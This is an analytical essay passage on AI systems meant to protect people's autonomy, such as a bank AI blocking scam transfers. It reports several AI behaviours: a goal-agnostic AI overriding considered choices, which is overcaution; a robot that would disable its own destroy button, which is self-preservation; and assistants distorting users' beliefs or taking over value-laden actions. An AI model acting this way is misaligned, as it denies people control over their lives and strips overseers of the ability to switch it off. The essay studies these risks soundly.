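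A goal-agnostic AI might seem to avoid paternalism altogether, because an AI like Heitzig and Potham's robot has no beliefs about what would benefit anybody. It would not judge whether the religious community is good for the saver, or whether parents should leave money to their children. It also doesn't need to infer his wishes from three months of behaviour that a manipulator has shaped. It would object to the transfer only because he could do less without money.

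This keeps the designers' opinions about religion and family out of the decision, but it doesn't stop the AI from interfering. Suppose the saver can reach 64 goals while he has his savings, including giving them all away, and 4 goals once they are gone. If the AI allows the transfer, he has 6 bits of power today and 2 bits from tomorrow. If it blocks the transfer permanently, he loses one goal and has log₂ 63, or 5.98 bits, every day. Leaving aside what the recipients would gain, the AI should block the transfer by this measure, whether he is a victim of fraud or has wanted to endow a hospital all his life.

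A goal-aware AI could at least sometimes tell the hospital donor from the fraud victim. So an AI that takes no view of what is good for people may override more of their considered choices than one that tries to understand them.

Critics can also say that the AI does take a view, because somebody has to decide which options are meaningful. Removing the forty shades of green from the list of goals, for example, means judging what matters in a life. The objection would remain even if the list were perfect. Someone who gives everything away to live as a hermit may think that most of the options he loses weren't worth having. If an AI stops him to preserve those options, it has decided that having them matters more than the life he chose.

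Defenders can reply that some value judgements are much less intrusive than others. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that money, health and accurate information are useful. The designers can also publish the list before the AI interacts with anyone, so that the public can dispute it, and let each person add their own goals.

That argument supports goal-agnostic help as a default for strangers, or for people who can't say what they want, but it hardly justifies overruling someone who has understood his options and used them. The AI would still be deciding how much freedom he must keep, even though it doesn't choose his goals.

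### Respecting a will and preserving options

Followers of Immanuel Kant would object here. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, criticises a different design, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should learn people's preferences and help to satisfy them. In her example, a patient refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. An AI that satisfies preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian AI would respect her refusal first and help her with her fear second. Wright thinks the preference-satisfying AI reverses this order because it values the patient's choice only as a means to her overall good.

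The objection also applies, perhaps more strongly, to an AI that preserves options. This AI would value the patient's ability to choose but give no authority to the choice she makes. An untreated illness will close off much of what she could do later, so the AI has a reason to push her into treatment without making any claim about what she really wants.

The best answer is to make preserving options the AI's goal when it deals with the patient's circumstances, and to treat her will as a limit on how it pursues that goal. The AI could find her a less painful treatment, keep the appointment open and argue with her honestly, but it couldn't trick her into going to the clinic. It could likewise try to get the saver's companion shut down and look for a way to recover his money later, but it would leave an informed decision to him. This means the AI will sometimes have to let people make choices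 that ruin them.

Kantians still have to say whose will they are respecting. Nobody manipulated Wright's patient into her fear. If a chatbot had spent three months making her afraid, treating her refusal as her own will might mean deferring to the chatbot. A Kantian AI therefore has to judge whether someone has been manipulated, just as a soft paternalist does.

### How current assistants behave

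Ordinary AI assistants already have to decide how far to go along with their users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, other Claude models classified and summarised the conversations. The researchers looked for three risks: that the AI would distort a person's beliefs about reality, make value judgements for them, or take over actions that depend on their values.

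Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The AI rarely intervened without being asked. Some users asked for every line of their romantic messages, and it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". A few later wrote that they regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others asked the AI to confirm that people were spying on them, and it did. Some of them acted on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships, and most expressed no regret. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations,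 and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a lower bound, because a user who regrets a message the next day may never tell the AI.

Delegating a choice doesn't always mean losing autonomy. Prunkl's *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI* gives the example of a busy woman who asks a friend to do her shopping and choose whatever he likes. She keeps her autonomy because she handed over the task voluntarily and knew what she was agreeing to. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself. Somebody who hates writing messages may be happy to send one that Claude wrote.

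Prepared questions make it easier to compare models. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another took points off each reply for faults on a fixed list.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
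|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the AI needs | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants guidance without being given the answer | 33.5% |
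| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |

The scores varied widely between developers. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting users' unusual values, where they scored 25.1%. The bank's AI needs both abilities, because it should question the saver's fake fund but shouldn't try to talk a hermit out of living in poverty.

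Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. However, several of the newest models tested asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. The test also counts an AI's refusal to be a companion as support for agency, which some users would dispute. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, their scores agreed with one another less than the scoring model's scores agreed with their average.

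Developers can train for this kind of behaviour. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates several replies and picks one with a formula. The formula rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy, and penalises dependency and coercion. The paper's test also counts overprotection as a failure, which is unusual and useful. The system scored 0.07 higher than models trained on people's preferences and was about as supportive. But the score came from the same kind of formula that picked the replies, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

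### Why approval is a weak test

Users' ratings don't reliably show whether an AI respects their autonomy. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share fell below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret.

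This is expected, because people who have noticed a deception are no longer fully deceived. The saver would give his companion a thumbs up until the money disappeared. Developers therefore can't take good ratings as evidence that users have kept control. But the result doesn't show that people prefer to lose control, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

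Training on ratings could spread the problem. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model that predicts which replies people will like. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 test conversations that invited the AI to take over, and kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies. One of Anthropic's preference models then chose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked without it. The preference model was therefore better than raw ratings would suggest, but it offered no protection. Disempowerment was also hard to measure, because the model that judged the replies sometimes passed or failed identical advice depending on whether it came with a phrase like "but you know best".

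Ratings can also reflect things other than the AI's behaviour. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to talk to an AI rated it more highly than people who chose a human but got an AI, although another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. People can also rate a result highly but object to how the AI achieved it. The 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) generally considered an AI agent's work successful, but all of them named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. They wanted the final say even over an email they had asked the agent to send.

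Disapproval is no better a test. The 85-year-old at the bank would have rated the staff as low as possible on the day they saved his money. It would be more reliable to ask people again after a few weeks away from the AI that influenced them. Even that wouldn't have worked for the woman who believed in the fake Musk, since her daughters say she still talks to him.

### Giving up freedom on purpose

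People often give up freedom deliberately, as when they sleep, sign contracts, marry or take religious vows. An AI that maximised everyone's options might stop them, so the forum post *Optimizing for Agency?* proposes that people be able to reduce their agency voluntarily, whether for a night or permanently.

An AI that measures what a person can do over a whole day or week would let her sleep, because without sleep she would soon be able to do very little. A vow is harder to accommodate, because its purpose is to close off options. Suppose a woman joins a convent, and a protective AI secretly keeps her old flat and job available in case she changes her mind. This leaves her with more options, but it prevents her from making the commitment she wanted.

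Commitments also matter to other people. A bank won't lend to someone whose protective AI will cancel any repayment that leaves her short of money. An AI that cancels all of a person's promises takes away her ability to make promises that others can rely on. An AI designed to preserve people's options should count that ability as one of those options.

Some limits on choice may still be justified. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. A protector could apply a weaker version of this idea by asking for more evidence the harder a choice is to undo. It might accept someone's decision to go to sleep for the night without question, ask a novice to wait a few months before her final vows, and require strong evidence that a manipulator wasn't behind an irreversible decision. If the evidence is there,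 a soft paternalist has to let the person go ahead. Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis, and this exception seems right.

The hardest request to handle is to be left unprotected. During the debate on Singapore's law, opposition member of parliament Hazel Poa suggested letting people opt out, arguing that they have the right to decide how to use their own money. Sun answered that the law's time limits already balanced protection against autonomy. An opt-out would respect people who understand the risk and don't want the police watching over them. But if it took effect immediately, scammers would begin by telling their victims to use it.

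People can choose their own protections long before anyone tries to cheat them. Singapore's banks, for example, let customers lock part of their savings so that nobody can transfer it digitally. The saver could similarly have told the bank's AI in January that any request to switch it off should take effect only after seven days and a call to his sister. In June, he might object that a decision he made when he was more nervous now controls his life. His objection would be reasonable, because people do change their minds for good reasons, but the arrangement gives his earlier decision priority for only a week, a length he chose himself.

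### Who restrains the protector?

An AI that can refuse any payment the saver makes is a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense, however kindly it behaves. Its behavior also depends on whoever gives it instructions. *AuAu* (2026) reports that a simple authoritarian instruction from the operator greatly increased the authoritarian tendencies of 15 of the 17 language models tested. Bank software that blocks scams could likewise be instructed to block donations to an opposition party.

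Several safeguards would limit this power, but a coercer can try to exploit each of them:

| Safeguard | What a coercer can do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| People opt in | Make him cancel, or target people who never joined | Signing up before there is any pressure |
| He can dismiss it | Tell him to switch it off | A notice period and a call to someone he trusts |
| It gives its reasons | Learn how to avoid detection | Showing the exact triggers only to independent auditors |
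| He can appeal | Tell him what to say | Deciding on evidence about the recipient |
| He can use a rival | Send him to the one with the weakest protection | Making the notice period apply when he switches |

The right to dismiss the protector is the most important safeguard and the easiest to abuse. Heitzig and Potham's robot would disable its own destroy button if it predicted that somebody would press it, so this right has to be a fixed limit on the AI rather than one more factor in its decisions. But if someone can remove a protection in a minute, a manipulator needs only a minute to get past it. Somebody had raised the daily limit on the 85-year-old's account from $3,000 to $200,000 shortly before he arrived at the bank.

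A notice period solves this problem better for deception than for threats. The saver loses very little by waiting a week if the fund is fake. In the password case, the agent threatens to publish the emails at five o'clock, and the employee may suffer because she can't switch off her protection in time to comply. The protector would have to let her act at once when she is threatened, and concentrate on stopping the blackmailer.

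Competition also gives customers only limited protection against overcautious providers. A bank has a reason to be careful, because it will lose customers if it blocks too many legitimate payments. But scammers can exploit the choice of banks too. In one of the Straits Times cases, they told their victim to open an account at another bank and move her money there. Singapore's orders address this by covering seven major banks, and others where necessary. However, as more providers have to follow the same rule, customers have fewer alternatives if the rule is bad. Rivals that run on the same underlying model may also share its faults.

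Reasons and appeals work better because they don't depend on what the victim wants while someone is pressuring him. Someone under a Singapore order can appeal by showing that the recipient is legitimate, or that he has accepted other safeguards. A coached victim will find it hard to prove that a fake fund is real. The weakness is that the Commissioner of Police has the final say on appeals against his own force's orders. An AI company that heard appeals against its own AI would have the same conflict of interest, so an outside body should hear them.

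Good safeguards on one power can also be useless if the protector has another power without them. Fawzi points out in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* that Singapore's police can freeze accounts under a separate law that sets no maximum period, requires no reasons and allows no appeal short of going to court. The saver's bank might similarly give its protective AI strict rules but let its fraud department ignore them.

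The arrangement that holds up best under pressure is probably one in which he signs up in advance, can dismiss the protector for any reason after a short notice period, and can appeal to somebody independent in the meantime. The protector can then overrule him for a week at most, far less power than Pettit's doorkeeper has. A patient manipulator can outlast a week, and the false Musk outlasted six months. His victim still believed in him when the police order against her ended in January 2026. By then she had been diagnosed with psychosis, and her daughters now manage her money under a lasting power of attorney, a document in which a person names in advance who should decide for her if she loses the capacity to do so.
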